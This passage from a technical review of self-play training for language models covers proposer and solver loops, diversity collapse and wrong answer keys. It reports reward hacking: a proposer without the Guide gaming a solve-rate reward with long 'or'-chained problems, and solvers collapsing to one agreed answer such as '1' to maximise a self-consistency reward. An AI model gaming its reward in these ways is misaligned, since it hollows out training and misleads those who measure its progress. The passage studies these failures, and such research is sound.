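After 6.3 million generations, the small model had also proved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did in four attempts at each. This is weak evidence of which model is better at mathematics, because the small one had eight attempts at every theorem in every round and trained on its successes, while the large one wasn't trained on these theorems as part of the experiment.

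### Conclusions chained with "or"

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the proposer's reward depended only on the solve rate. After about four million generations, the proposer began writing many more problems that the solver could prove. The solver had more to train on, but it proved fewer of the original theorems than the solver in the full system.

The extra problems were long and contrived. The share of the proposer's problems with conclusions made of several statements joined by "or" rose to more than 80%, compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. The average conclusion also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. With the Guide, both figures stayed close to those of the original theorems.

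A likely reason for the drift is that "or" lets a proposer adjust the difficulty without adding any mathematics. For example, a problem might claim that, for every whole number *n*, either *n*² + *n* is divisible by 4, or *n*³ is greater than 1,000, or *n*² + *n* is even. The last part is always true and easy to prove, so the whole claim is true, but a solver that starts on either of the other parts will fail. Adding more parts like these can lower the solve rate without making the problem unsolvable, which the reward favours. The solver mainly learns to search for the easy part.

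For example, both versions of the proposer received the same theorem about the side lengths of a triangle, which the solver could prove only by treating different orderings of the sides separately. Late in training, the proposer in the full system wrote a version of the theorem that assumed one ordering, a useful step towards the proof. The proposer without the Guide wrote a convoluted list of alternatives.

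These problems are degenerate rather than impossible, in the terms used for mazes. They are valid, the solver sometimes proves them, and the compiler grades every proof correctly. They would pass a check on validity or difficulty.

### How much does each part contribute?

Bailey and colleagues compared the full system with several reduced versions. To estimate how many theorems each would eventually prove, they fitted a curve to its results:

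*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R*(*C*) is the share proved after *C* generations, *R*₀ is the starting share, *C*mid sets where the curve rises, and *B* sets how sharply it rises. The important number is *A*, the ceiling the curve approaches.

| Version | Proposer receives an unproved theorem | Proposer trains | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ceiling of 67.1% |
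| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than both, better than reinforcement learning alone |
| No target theorem | No | Yes | No | No better than reinforcement learning alone |

Giving the proposer an unproved theorem to work from had the largest effect. Without one, the proposer followed a fixed request for an interesting theorem from any area of mathematics. It learned to write many difficult but solvable problems, but these did not measurably help with the original theorems.

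This version also lacked the Guide, so it should be compared with the version that had a target theorem but no Guide, which did substantially better than reinforcement learning alone. A solve-rate reward can therefore support useful training, at least for several million generations, if something else keeps the problems relevant.

Some evidence also suggests that the related problems served as steps towards their targets. Bailey and colleagues looked at the last 300 theorems that the full system proved. As the solver came closer to proving each theorem, it trained more often on the problems written for that theorem. The practice may have helped, but the same pattern could have appeared even if it didn't, because the proposer and solver were both improving throughout the run.

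Freezing the proposer prevents it from learning to game the reward, and is much simpler than adding a judge. Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof used a fixed proposer. But in Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the solver soon learned most of what it could from the frozen proposer's problems. The number of problems suitable for training fell steadily, and with few left, the system was doing little more than ordinary reinforcement learning. Even the proposer that drifted into chains of "or" led to more proved theorems than the frozen one.

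The Guide's own contribution is harder to establish. The Guide raised the ceiling by 1.6 percentage points. When the team refitted the full system's curve to 100 random halves of the data, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about any smaller difference. The difference here is larger, but it depends on two fitted ceilings, both uncertain. If each has a standard deviation of 1.1 points and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is 1.1 × √2, or about 1.6 points, which is as large as the estimated benefit.

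Refitting one run also can't measure how much the result varies between runs. Bailey and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random seeds, so the gap could be partly due to chance in training.

The full system was ahead of the version without the Guide at every point in training, and this comparison doesn't depend on the fitted curves. But the measure is cumulative, so an early lead tends to persist. The lead also existed before four million generations, when the flood of contrived problems began, so preventing that flood can't explain all of it. The Guide may have helped earlier by favouring more relevant problems.

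The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that the Guide kept the problems short and clear, and weaker evidence that this led to more proofs. A longer run could show whether it did. If problems written without the Guide stay useless, the gap should widen as the remaining theorems get harder.

### When the solver stops varying its answers

The proposer can also lose its training signal because of a change in the solver. Language models choose their words partly at random, and entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible choices. For a single choice it is

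*H* = −Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

where *q*ᵢ is the probability of option *i*. Using natural logarithms, a model that is equally likely to pick either of two options has an entropy of 0.69. If it picks one of them 99% of the time, the entropy is about 0.06.

Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy because it makes successful answers more likely. If this goes too far, the solver writes almost the same proof in all eight attempts, so they all succeed or all fail. If each attempt independently had an even chance of success, all eight would have the same result less than 1% of the time.

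Solve rates then cluster at 0 and 1, where the proposer earns nothing. The reward doesn't indicate which problems were nearly within the solver's reach, or favor one kind of problem over another. The same would happen under R-Zero's formula, since a solver that always gives the same answer is fully self-consistent, even when that answer is wrong.

Bailey and colleagues observed this when they trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group. The solver's entropy fell quickly and the proposer failed to learn. The projected ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play, so the proposer and Guide had added nothing.

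Their preferred method, which trains only on correct proofs of problems with a solve rate of at most one half, avoided the collapse. One likely reason is that it stops reinforcing proofs of a problem once the solver can usually prove it. The proposer's problems may also have helped. When the team used this method on the original theorems alone, entropy declined slowly, but it stayed stable when they added the proposer's problems. Bailey and colleagues suggest that new problems keep the solver's answers varied, and that varied answers give the proposer a reward to learn from.

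They don't rule out CISPO and similar methods. They suggest adding an entropy bonus, like the one that helped PAIRED's maze builder, or a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They tested neither, so how well either would work for the proposer is unknown.

### The Guide's rubric

The Guide relied on more human input than the name "self-guidance" suggests. Bailey and colleagues first did a long trial run, read the problems it produced and changed the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. Under the final rubric, a conclusion with several unrelated "or" clauses scores zero. The proposer followed this rule, which partly explains the low share of such conclusions in the full system. The low share doesn't show that the Guide would detect a kind of useless problem that its instructions don't describe.

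The original model was also poor at following the Guide's instructions, and only 54.7% of its judgements were in a usable format. Training it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini raised this to over 99%.

The Guide stayed frozen during self-play. Bailey and colleagues expect this to become a limitation on the hardest theorems, because the kind of practice problem that helps will change as the solver improves. They propose training the Guide to favour problems that soon lead to a proof of their target theorem. This would bring the reward closer to what Zhao and colleagues wanted to measure, although it would be hard to tell which of many practice problems had helped.

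All the experiments used a seven-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether a larger proposer would write better problems or find better ways to game the reward. The main measure also counts only theorems that the solver practised on, and gains on those may not carry over to new theorems. Lean makes the proposer's job unusually easy, since the compiler can grade any problem the proposer writes. For programming, the proposer would have to supply tests with each problem, and for a robot it would need a simulated world and a way to score success.

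Later work has taken up the warning. *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a concurrent self-play study, names Bailey and colleagues' work as the most closely related to its own and describes the proposer's behaviour as reward hacking. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) cites both the proposer's drift and the loss of entropy as risks that need monitoring.

Yoshiyama and colleagues still reward their proposer by solve rate, using R-Zero's triangular formula but replacing agreement among the solver's answers with its actual success rate. Their system trains an eight-billion-parameter model on one difficult programming problem at a time. The proposer receives that problem and writes related exercises, each with a reference program whose outputs serve as the answer key. This raised accuracy by 35 percentage points without a checker for the original problem. The gain almost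 disappeared on problems that the starting model solved at most 10% of the time.

They also gave the proposer and solver separate trainable weights, because the two roles had pulled shared weights in conflicting directions. This supports Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that interference between the roles might explain why training the proposer helped so little in Absolute Zero.

These results fit the finding that a target problem can keep a solve-rate reward useful. They don't test whether a proposer needs a Guide in a long training run, since most of the improvement came in the first ten steps.

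## Generated problems that become more and more alike

Each of the theorems chained together with "or" was poor practice on its own. A proposer can also write problems that are correct, clear and at the right difficulty but still teach the solver little, because nearly all of them are the same problem. Researchers call this diversity collapse.

Generated problems become more alike because reinforcement learning can reward only the questions that the proposer writes. Suppose questions about dividing polynomials happen to earn high rewards in the first round. The proposer writes more of them in the second round and fewer about geometry, so geometry questions have fewer chances to be rewarded, even though they would earn just as much. Meanwhile, the solver practises on polynomials and gets good at them. The proposer can make the questions hard enough again by changing the numbers or adding a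 condition, which is a much smaller step than changing the subject, so the next round comes from the same narrow set. No single question games the reward, so a check that looks at questions one at a time will pass them all.

Language models write a narrow range of queries even before this training. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 queries each without any examples, and estimated the number of distinct kinds with the Vendi score, which the SPADE experiments also used. The queries from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5 were the most varied, scoring 12.0 and 11.1, but a standard collection of only 175 example instructions scored 20.0.

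### New wording for an old problem

R-Zero already penalises questions that resemble others in the same batch, but Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-Diverse* that this isn't enough. The penalty relies on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. In their runs of R-Zero, the penalty fell during training while the questions became more alike in the method needed to solve them, which they call a "diversity illusion". For example, one group of generated questions asks for the smallest *n* such that *n*, *n* + 1 and *n* + 2 are divisible by three given numbers. The numbers are 3, 4 and 5 in one question and 5, 7 and 11 in another, but the same method solves both. POET's first novelty measure had a similar weakness. R-Zero's penalty also compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can reuse a question from an earlier round without being penalised.

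R-Diverse compares solution methods instead. A coding model turns each question into a short Python function that solves it, with letters in place of names such as "apples" and the numbers kept separate from the calculation. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels then become almost the same function. A second model converts each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar functions. The system stores the embeddings of usable questions from all earlier rounds and subtracts a penalty from the proposer's reward:

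penalty = ½ × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

The first part of the penalty discourages copies of a single old question, and the second discourages questions from an area the proposer has already covered heavily. If a new question has a similarity of 0.9 to its closest match and 0.35 on average, the penalty is 0.25. The reward for difficulty is at most 0.5 in this version, so even a question of ideal difficulty would lose half its reward. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, to keep it from losing earlier skills as the questions change.

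Li and colleagues ran R-Zero and R-Diverse for five rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 42.6 on seven mathematics tests before training. R-Zero reached 49.1 in the third round but fell to 42.9 by the fifth. R-Diverse kept improving and finished at 52.6. With the eight-billion-parameter model, R-Diverse finished at 56.5 and R-Zero at 53.1.

GPT-4o also judged whether each new question duplicated any of its three closest matches from earlier rounds. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse. These shares are probably too high, because the judge was told to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same technique, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. The rise in R-Zero could be partly due to its growing store of old questions, which makes a close match more likely. But R-Diverse's store grew too, and its share still fell.

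### Checking that the problems still get harder

A penalty for similar questions might push the proposer towards questions that are new but easy. To check this, Li and colleagues took 200 questions from each round of R-Diverse, had GPT-4o supply the reference answers, and tested the solver from every round on every set. The table shows the percentage of questions each solver answered correctly.

| Questions from | Untrained solver | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 | Solver 4 | Solver 5 |
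|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
| Round 2 | 44.0 | 50.5 | 54.0 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Round 3 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 51.5 | 53.0 | 56.5 |
| Round 4 | 40.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| Round 5 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 50.5 |

In each round, the proposer trains against the solver from the round before. The scores for those pairings are 47.5, 50.5, 49.5, 48.0 and 47.0, all close to the target of 50. As with the success rates in Craftax, staying near the target doesn't show progress by itself. Each row shows whether the solver improves on fixed questions, and each column shows whether the questions get harder for a fixed solver. The last solver scores 13 points higher than the untrained one on the first set, and the untrained solver scores 8.5 points lower on the last set than on the first.

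The evidence that the solver improved is stronger than the evidence that the questions got harder. With 200 questions per set, sampling alone gives the difference between two sets a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a drop of 8.5 points is only suggestive. A lower score can also mean that more questions or answers are wrong. One of the first-round questions that Li and colleagues publish asks for the smallest *n* such that *n*² has twice as many divisors as *n*, but no such number exists because a square always has an odd number of divisors. They didn't publish the same table for R-Zero, so it is also unclear whether the extra variety affected how quickly difficulty rose.

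### Variety that stalls after one round

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* tracked R-Zero with several measures. The Vendi score and epiplexity, an estimate of how much structure a model can learn from the questions, both stopped changing after the second round. A measure of shared wording and the proportion of questions whose embeddings were far from all earlier ones had been flat from the start, so neither showed the collapse when it happened.

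In this case the questions also became too easy. Between the first and second rounds, the estimated solve rate rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the four-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the eight-billion-parameter model. By the fifth round, 6.4% of the larger proposer's questions had an estimated solve rate between 0.3 and 0.7, the range that R-Zero keeps for training.

The proposed fix, vocabulary dropout, limits which tokens (words or pieces of words) the proposer can use. It blocks a random 15% or 25% of them, apart from those needed for formatting, and draws a new selection for every batch. The proposer can't settle on a fixed template because some of its usual words are always missing. The block applies both while the proposer trains and while it writes questions for the solver.

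Blocking 25% of tokens roughly halved the overlap in wording, added about 15 to the Vendi score and raised epiplexity by about 35%. In the larger model, the solver averaged 43.8 on six mathematics tests over three runs, compared with 39.4 for ordinary R-Zero and 38.9 for the untrained model. But the answer key was less reliable, with 32% of the proposer's answers correct in the last round, compared with 38% without blocking.

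### A separate place for each kind of problem

A penalty reduces the reward for repetition. Quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary methods, instead prevents one successful kind of solution from crowding out the rest. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible solutions into cells by some feature and keeps the best one found in each. A new solution competes only with the one already in its cell, so if the cells are topics, a good polynomial question can't replace a weaker geometry question.

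*SPARQ* (2025) used this approach to build a fixed set of problems, scored by solve rate. *DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) keeps updating the archive while the model trains. It sorts school mathematics problems by setting, such as scientific or recreational, and scores them by learnability. The model rewrites an existing problem to fit a low-scoring category, and the new version replaces an archived problem only if it scores higher.

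One version of the system changes only a problem's setting and keeps the calculation the same. Another can also add irrelevant sentences or change the mathematics. For comparison, Röpke and colleagues ran the same archive with fresh copies of the original problems and no rewriting. All three started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Training | School problems | School problems with an extra clause | MATH-500 (competition problems) | Unfamiliar problems written by GPT-5 |
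|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 77.4% | 68.0% | 86.6% |
| Original problems only | 87.6% | 64.2% | 63.2% | 79.6% |
| New settings | 94.1% | 84.1% | 67.4% | 86.6% |
| New settings, distractions and mathematics | 94.1% | 83.7% | 69.6% | 89.0% |

Changing only the settings helped a lot with the kind of problem the model had practised, so variety in wording has some value. But on the last two tests, only the version that also changed the mathematics scored above the untrained model. This fits the idea of a diversity illusion, although the gains were smaller than the margins of error, which are about 3 to 4 points on those tests.

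Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, borrows the idea of separate cells without storing a problem in each. The system, Prism, groups about 12,500 existing competition problems into 128 clusters by their embeddings. It then counts how often the proposer's questions fall into each cluster, giving more weight to recent ones, and carries the counts over from round to round. The proposer's reward is

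*r* = *g*(*p*) × (1 + 5*e*^(−*n*/*m*))

where *n* is the count for the question's cluster and *m* is the average count. The difficulty score *g*(*p*) depends on *p*, the share of the solver's answers that agree. It peaks at 1 when *p* is 0.75, and is 0 if *p* is below 0.5 or above 0.9. A question with the ideal *p* earns 6 in a cluster the proposer has never used, about 2.8 in one with an average count, and barely more than 1 in one with ten times the average. Because the two parts multiply, a question that is too easy earns nothing however unusual it is.

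The untrained Qwen3-4B-Base wrote questions in 89 of the 128 clusters. After training with R-Zero, its questions covered 65 clusters, and one cluster received 951 questions, almost all about polynomial divisibility. Prism's questions covered 107 clusters. Mishra acknowledges that this measure favours Prism, because Prism's reward uses the same clusters.

Prism also scored higher than R-Zero on all seven mathematics tests, by 4.0 points on one set of competition problems and 1.4 on MATH-500. The comparison is less secure than it looks because Mishra reports rerunning R-Zero under matched conditions, but five of the seven R-Zero scores are identical, to two decimal places, to those in Li and colleagues' paper. Adding only the new reward to R-Zero raised the MATH-500 score by 0.86 points, or about four questions out of 500. That reward also changed the preferred level of agreement from one half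 to three-quarters, so the gain may not come from variety. When the variety bonus had a weight of 1 or 8 instead of 5, Prism scored below R-Zero.

### More problems with nothing new to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offer a general explanation. They argue that self-play stalls when each round's data stops adding learnable information, even if the system keeps writing questions and collecting reward. They measure this information with epiplexity, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduced to capture what a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. The calculation considers every model *P* that fits within a given size and computing budget, and finds the one that minimises

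|*P*| + E[log(1/*P*(*X*))]

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the expected length of the extra description needed for whatever the model can't predict in the data *X*. Epiplexity is the first term for the best model. A thousand copies of one sum have low epiplexity because a tiny model can predict them. Random digits also have low epiplexity, because no model can predict them and a bigger one wouldn't help. Problems with many different learnable patterns have high epiplexity. The value also depends on the learner, because a pattern that is too complex for a small model is effectively random to it.

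Liu and colleagues draw three recommendations from this. Improvements in the solver should feed back into the proposer and the grader, the system should look for outside information, and the model's capacity should grow from round to round. They argue that capacity must grow because a fixed model can represent only so much structure. Once the problems exceed that limit, the extra structure is noise to the model, its progress stops, and the loop drifts back to easy problems. They suggest adding parameters, having a small proposer train a larger solver, or allowing longer reasoning in later rounds.

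Their experiments support only part of this. To estimate the epiplexity of Absolute Zero's Python tasks, they trained models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on them. For each model, they added up how much worse it predicted each token on first sight than after training. Tasks where the missing piece was the program contained much more learnable information than those where it was an input or output. As the models got larger, the estimate first rose and then fell, which Liu and colleagues attribute to larger models memorising the data. So capacity affects how much a model learns, but increasing it doesn't always make the model learn more.

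The second experiment ran Absolute Zero for nine rounds with a three-billion-parameter model. On tasks that asked for a program's input, the solver's reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94. Epiplexity was about 49,000 bits in five rounds and between 162,000 and 184,000 in the other four, with no steady trend. This shows that a rising reward doesn't guarantee more learnable information. But the jumps between the two levels may come partly from the estimation method, which uses whichever pass through the data gives the lowest total, so a small change in the data could switch it to a different pass.

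Neither experiment enlarged a model during self-play or tested whether loops with more learnable information keep improving for longer. Liu and colleagues describe the experiments as diagnostic and accept that some learnable structure may be useless for the task. The call for growing capacity is a reasonable hypothesis that they haven't tested.

### Does variety cause better learning?

The best evidence that variety helps comes from removing or isolating it. When Li and colleagues dropped only the penalty for questions that resemble old ones, R-Diverse's average score fell from 52.6 to 49.9. However, they report one score per version and don't show how much results vary between runs.

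The vocabulary dropout experiments also tested the questions outside the loop, by training a fresh four-billion-parameter model on last-round questions from the eight-billion-parameter runs whose answers GPT-5-mini had confirmed. The model averaged 41.3 with questions written under dropout and 38.2 with ordinary R-Zero questions. Wrong answers can't explain that gap, but difficulty might, since the dropout questions were also longer and contained more numbers. Inside the loop, the amount of training data also complicates the comparison. In the last round, the larger proposer generated 1,408 questions of suitable difficulty with dropout and 510 without, so dropout gave its solver almost three times as many to train on.

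The same experiments show that more varied questions can come with worse learning. Blocking 25% of tokens also made the smaller proposer's questions more varied, but its solver averaged 36.5, compared with 38.3 without dropout and 39.3 with 15% blocked. When the larger model wrote questions for the smaller one, dropout lowered the solver's score by 1.4 points. Learning can also improve with little change in the questions. Two methods that keep the proposer's word choices from becoming too predictable raised the larger solver's average to about 41.5, yet the length and structure of the questions stayed within 2% of ordinary R-Zero's.

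Variety in solution methods therefore probably helps, but only while the questions are correct and not too hard for the solver. A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would train copies of one model on problem sets of equal size, with checked answers and matched solve rates, that differ only in how many solution methods they require.

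## Faulty problems and wrong answer keys in self-play

Varied problems of the right difficulty help little if the solver practises on wrong answers. A faulty problem has no definite answer, like a question that leaves out a necessary number or a program that prints something different each time it runs. A sound problem may still come with a wrong answer key.

Whether such errors affect the solver depends on its reward and on the gate, which decides what enters the training pool. A grounded reward comes from a check outside the model, such as running the code. A self-consistency reward increases as an answer agrees with more of the model's other answers to the same problem. It needs no outside answer key, but nothing outside the model can correct it.

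### Answer keys that get worse each round

In R-Zero, the solver's most common answer to a question serves as the answer key. Huang and colleagues compared these keys with GPT-4o's answers to 200 training questions from each of the first three rounds. The two matched on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

The questions were getting harder at the same time. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that majority answers are wrong much more often on harder questions. For example, Yoshiyama and colleagues sampled 512 programs from an untrained model for each of 28 hard programming problems and grouped the programs by their output. The largest group was correct for only ten of the problems.

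A second check of R-Zero, which used Gemini's answers as the reference, gave lower figures than the first and also covered the fourth round. The four-billion-parameter model's answer keys were 71.0%, 56.2%, 48.8% and 42.2% correct in rounds one to four. Its test score still rose in the third round, when about half the keys were wrong, and fell in the fourth.

When Huang and colleagues used one model as both proposer and solver, instead of two copies, only 32.6% of the answer keys were correct by the third round, and the test score fell after the first round. They suggest that a model answering its own questions is overconfident.

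They argue that wrong keys are not the main cause of R-Zero's decline, because models of different sizes peaked at different levels of key accuracy. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked when 70.6% of its keys were correct, and the four-billion-parameter model peaked at 48.8%. The gap is narrower in the following round, when both models' scores fell and the figures were 53.4% and 42.2%. There is still no common threshold, since the larger model improved with 48.8% of its keys correct while the smaller one declined with 53.4%. But a small model may tolerate fewer errors, so this doesn't rule out wrong keys as the main cause.

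Many of R-Zero's questions may have had no correct answer. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol judge 200 questions from each of five rounds, and the share it judged valid fell from 76.5% to 39.5%.

R-Zero's only defence is to keep questions on which the solver's answers partly agree. Huang and colleagues expected this filter to remove ambiguous questions, because these often produce very little agreement. Removing the filter lowered the average on mathematics tests from 49.1 to 47.4, and on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7. But *Questioning the Questions* reports that the filter increases the proportion of invalid questions. One likely reason is that it also removes clear questions that the solver nearly always answers the same way. If an ambiguous question splits the solver between two readings, its answers partly agree, so the filter keeps the question.

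*Questioning the Questions* also tested whether the invalid questions harm the solver. It compared training on two sets of 1,273 questions that shared 766 valid ones. The other 507 were invalid in one set, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the other while trying to preserve their subject and difficulty. The results indicated that the invalid questions contributed to the solver's decline. This is more direct evidence than the falling accuracy of the answer keys, although the repairs also introduced the work of a much stronger model.

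### Self-training that helps and then collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested the self-consistency reward without a proposer. They trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on human-written problems but withheld the answers. The model made 32 attempts at each problem, and an attempt earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer.

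At first this worked about as well as training on the real answers. On two of the three problem collections, the model's best scores on unseen tests matched those from training on the real answers. On the third, the DAPO collection of 17,398 harder problems, the score peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of what training on the real answers eventually achieved, then collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with a few meaningless words and the answer 1.

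The self-consistency reward rose suddenly just as test accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the reward depends only on agreement, so a model can earn the maximum by giving the same answer to every question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, training on majority votes drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

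*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked the same collapse in a smaller model. The model's average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, it answered 1 to almost every problem, and 1 was the correct answer to roughly 2.4% of the problems. In an example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), the model reasons correctly but gives 0 as its final answer.

Wrong majority answers don't always do this much damage. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that training on majority votes can resemble training on verified answers even when the votes are wrong. Random errors might partly cancel out, but in the collapse to 1, the errors all pushed towards the same answer.

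Weak majorities cause a further problem under GRPO's group comparison. If 80% of the attempts give the majority answer, each of them gets an advantage of 0.5. If only 20% do, each gets an advantage of 2, so the least trustworthy answer keys give each rewarded attempt the most weight. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the majority answer only when it is well ahead of the others. This guards against weak majorities, but a model that has already collapsed to one answer would easily meet that requirement.

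Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to stop training at the peak, which they could identify using real answers for 1% of the problems. The second was to take all the answer keys from the original model instead of updating them, which kept training stable and gave comparable scores. The last was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented collapse for three passes through the data. This worked even when they chose the easy problems without real answers, by how often the original model's answers agreed. But the reward on these problems soon settled near 0.9, so the model may have stayed stable partly because it had little left to learn.

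In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), answer keys became more accurate over three rounds when training began with easy problems that had real answers, so accuracy doesn't always decay. But the improvement may not last. When Yu and colleagues continued the method past the third round, the gains became marginal or negative, even for a seven-billion-parameter model.

### Seven combinations of gate and reward

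In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues varied the gate and the rewards separately in a full self-play loop. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, to predict what a Python program prints. The same model wrote the programs and their inputs.

The gate admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran without an error and printed the same output on two runs. Without the gate, any response in a readable format entered the pool.

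The solver made 16 attempts at each program. Under the grounded reward, an attempt earned 1 if it matched the program's real output and 0 otherwise. Under the self-consistency reward, an attempt earned the fraction of the 16 answers that matched its own, including itself.

The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight separate attempts. An attempt counted as correct if it matched the real output when the proposer was grounded, or the proposer's claimed output when it was ungrounded.

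These choices give eight combinations, and Pu and colleagues ran seven. They repeated all seven on a twin task that uses a small language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Each expression in this language has at most one correct value, and the model couldn't have seen the language before. The table gives the final accuracy on each task.

| Gate | Proposer | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
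|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

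In Python, every gated run reached an accuracy between 0.67 and 0.71, and every ungated run fell from 0.14 to almost zero. The gated runs also improved at working out a program's input and at writing code, while the ungated runs collapsed on both.

With the gate on, replacing the grounded solver reward with self-consistency lowered accuracy in Python by only 0.04. With the gate off, even a grounded reward failed, and Pu and colleagues found that the proposer began writing programs whose output depended on random ordering, how the computer displays decimals, or side effects. If a program prints a collection of words in a different order each time, the answer key records one order by chance, and a solver that traces the program correctly may still be marked wrong.

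### Sixteen answers that agree on something false

The self-consistency runs failed differently. Suppose a program rounds 2.5 to a whole number. Python prints 2 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, but the solver answers 3 in nine of 16 attempts, 2 in five and 2.5 in two. The table shows the GRPO advantages under both rewards.

| Answer | Attempts | Self-consistency reward | Advantage | Grounded reward | Advantage |
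|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.56 | +0.83 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 2 (correct) | 5 | 0.31 | −0.73 | 1 | +1.48 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.13 | −1.90 | 0 | −0.67 |

The grounded reward makes the correct answer more likely, while the self-consistency reward makes 3 more likely and 2 less likely, so the next group of answers will probably contain more 3s. Eventually all 16 attempts give 3. Each then earns the maximum reward of 1, so every advantage is 0 and the reward no longer changes the solver.

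Pu and colleagues measured this error as the gap between the solver's self-consistency reward and its true accuracy. In the example, the gap ends at 1. In the ungated Python runs with a self-consistency reward, the average gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 training steps, but it stayed low with the gate on.

The rounding program would pass the gate, so the gate doesn't prevent every false agreement. It probably helps because the solver's most common answer is right for most working programs, and the reward therefore usually favours correct answers. When a program crashes or has no fixed output, no answer is right, and the solver can only learn to agree with itself. Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on a false consensus, it earned more reward on faulty problems than on sound ones, so low reward didn't limit the faulty problems' influence on training.

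### Why a truthful proposer sped up the collapse

Giving the proposer access to the real outputs made the ungated Python run with a self-consistency solver collapse sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Both runs ended with nearly the same accuracy, 0.002 with the grounded proposer and 0.007 with the ungrounded one.

Their explanation is that a grounded proposer concentrates on clean programs with sharply defined answers. The solver's answers agree most easily on these programs, so it reaches a false consensus faster. The real outputs affect only which problems the proposer writes, because the solver's reward contains no information about them. With the gate on, training with the same pair of rewards reached an accuracy of 0.67.

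The explanation is plausible, but the results from the twin task don't support a general rule. In that task, the ungated self-consistency run with a grounded proposer ended at 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the run with an ungrounded proposer.

### A gate that leaks

Real gates are imperfect, so Pu and colleagues also tested partial ones. They used the combination with no grounded reward and admitted a random share of the programs that failed the check. At a leakage of 5%, one failed program in 20 entered the pool. The share of faulty programs in the pool depends on both the leakage and how many faulty programs the proposer writes.

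| Leakage | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0% | The gap between reward and true accuracy was 0.16 in training, and accuracy on the Python task was 0.674 |
| 5% | The gap rose to 0.44, but accuracy was still 0.668 |
| 20% | Accuracy was 0.651 |
| 40% | Accuracy was 0.004 |

The training measures began to diverge at 5% leakage, but task accuracy hardly changed until leakage reached somewhere between 20% and 40%, when it collapsed. Someone who tracked only task accuracy would have had little warning. Pu and colleagues suggest that replaying earlier problems protects accuracy for a while, though they haven't tested this.

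The collapse was hard to see in a broader test, which averaged results over a mixture of tasks. At 40% leakage, the model could no longer do the task it was practising, but its mixed average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. The average fell below its starting value only at 70% leakage. The failure was easier to see in comparison with the run without leakage, which averaged 0.619.

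Pu and colleagues compare this with earlier theory about noisy checkers. They treat the gate as a classifier and calculate

*J* = share of valid programs admitted − share of invalid programs admitted

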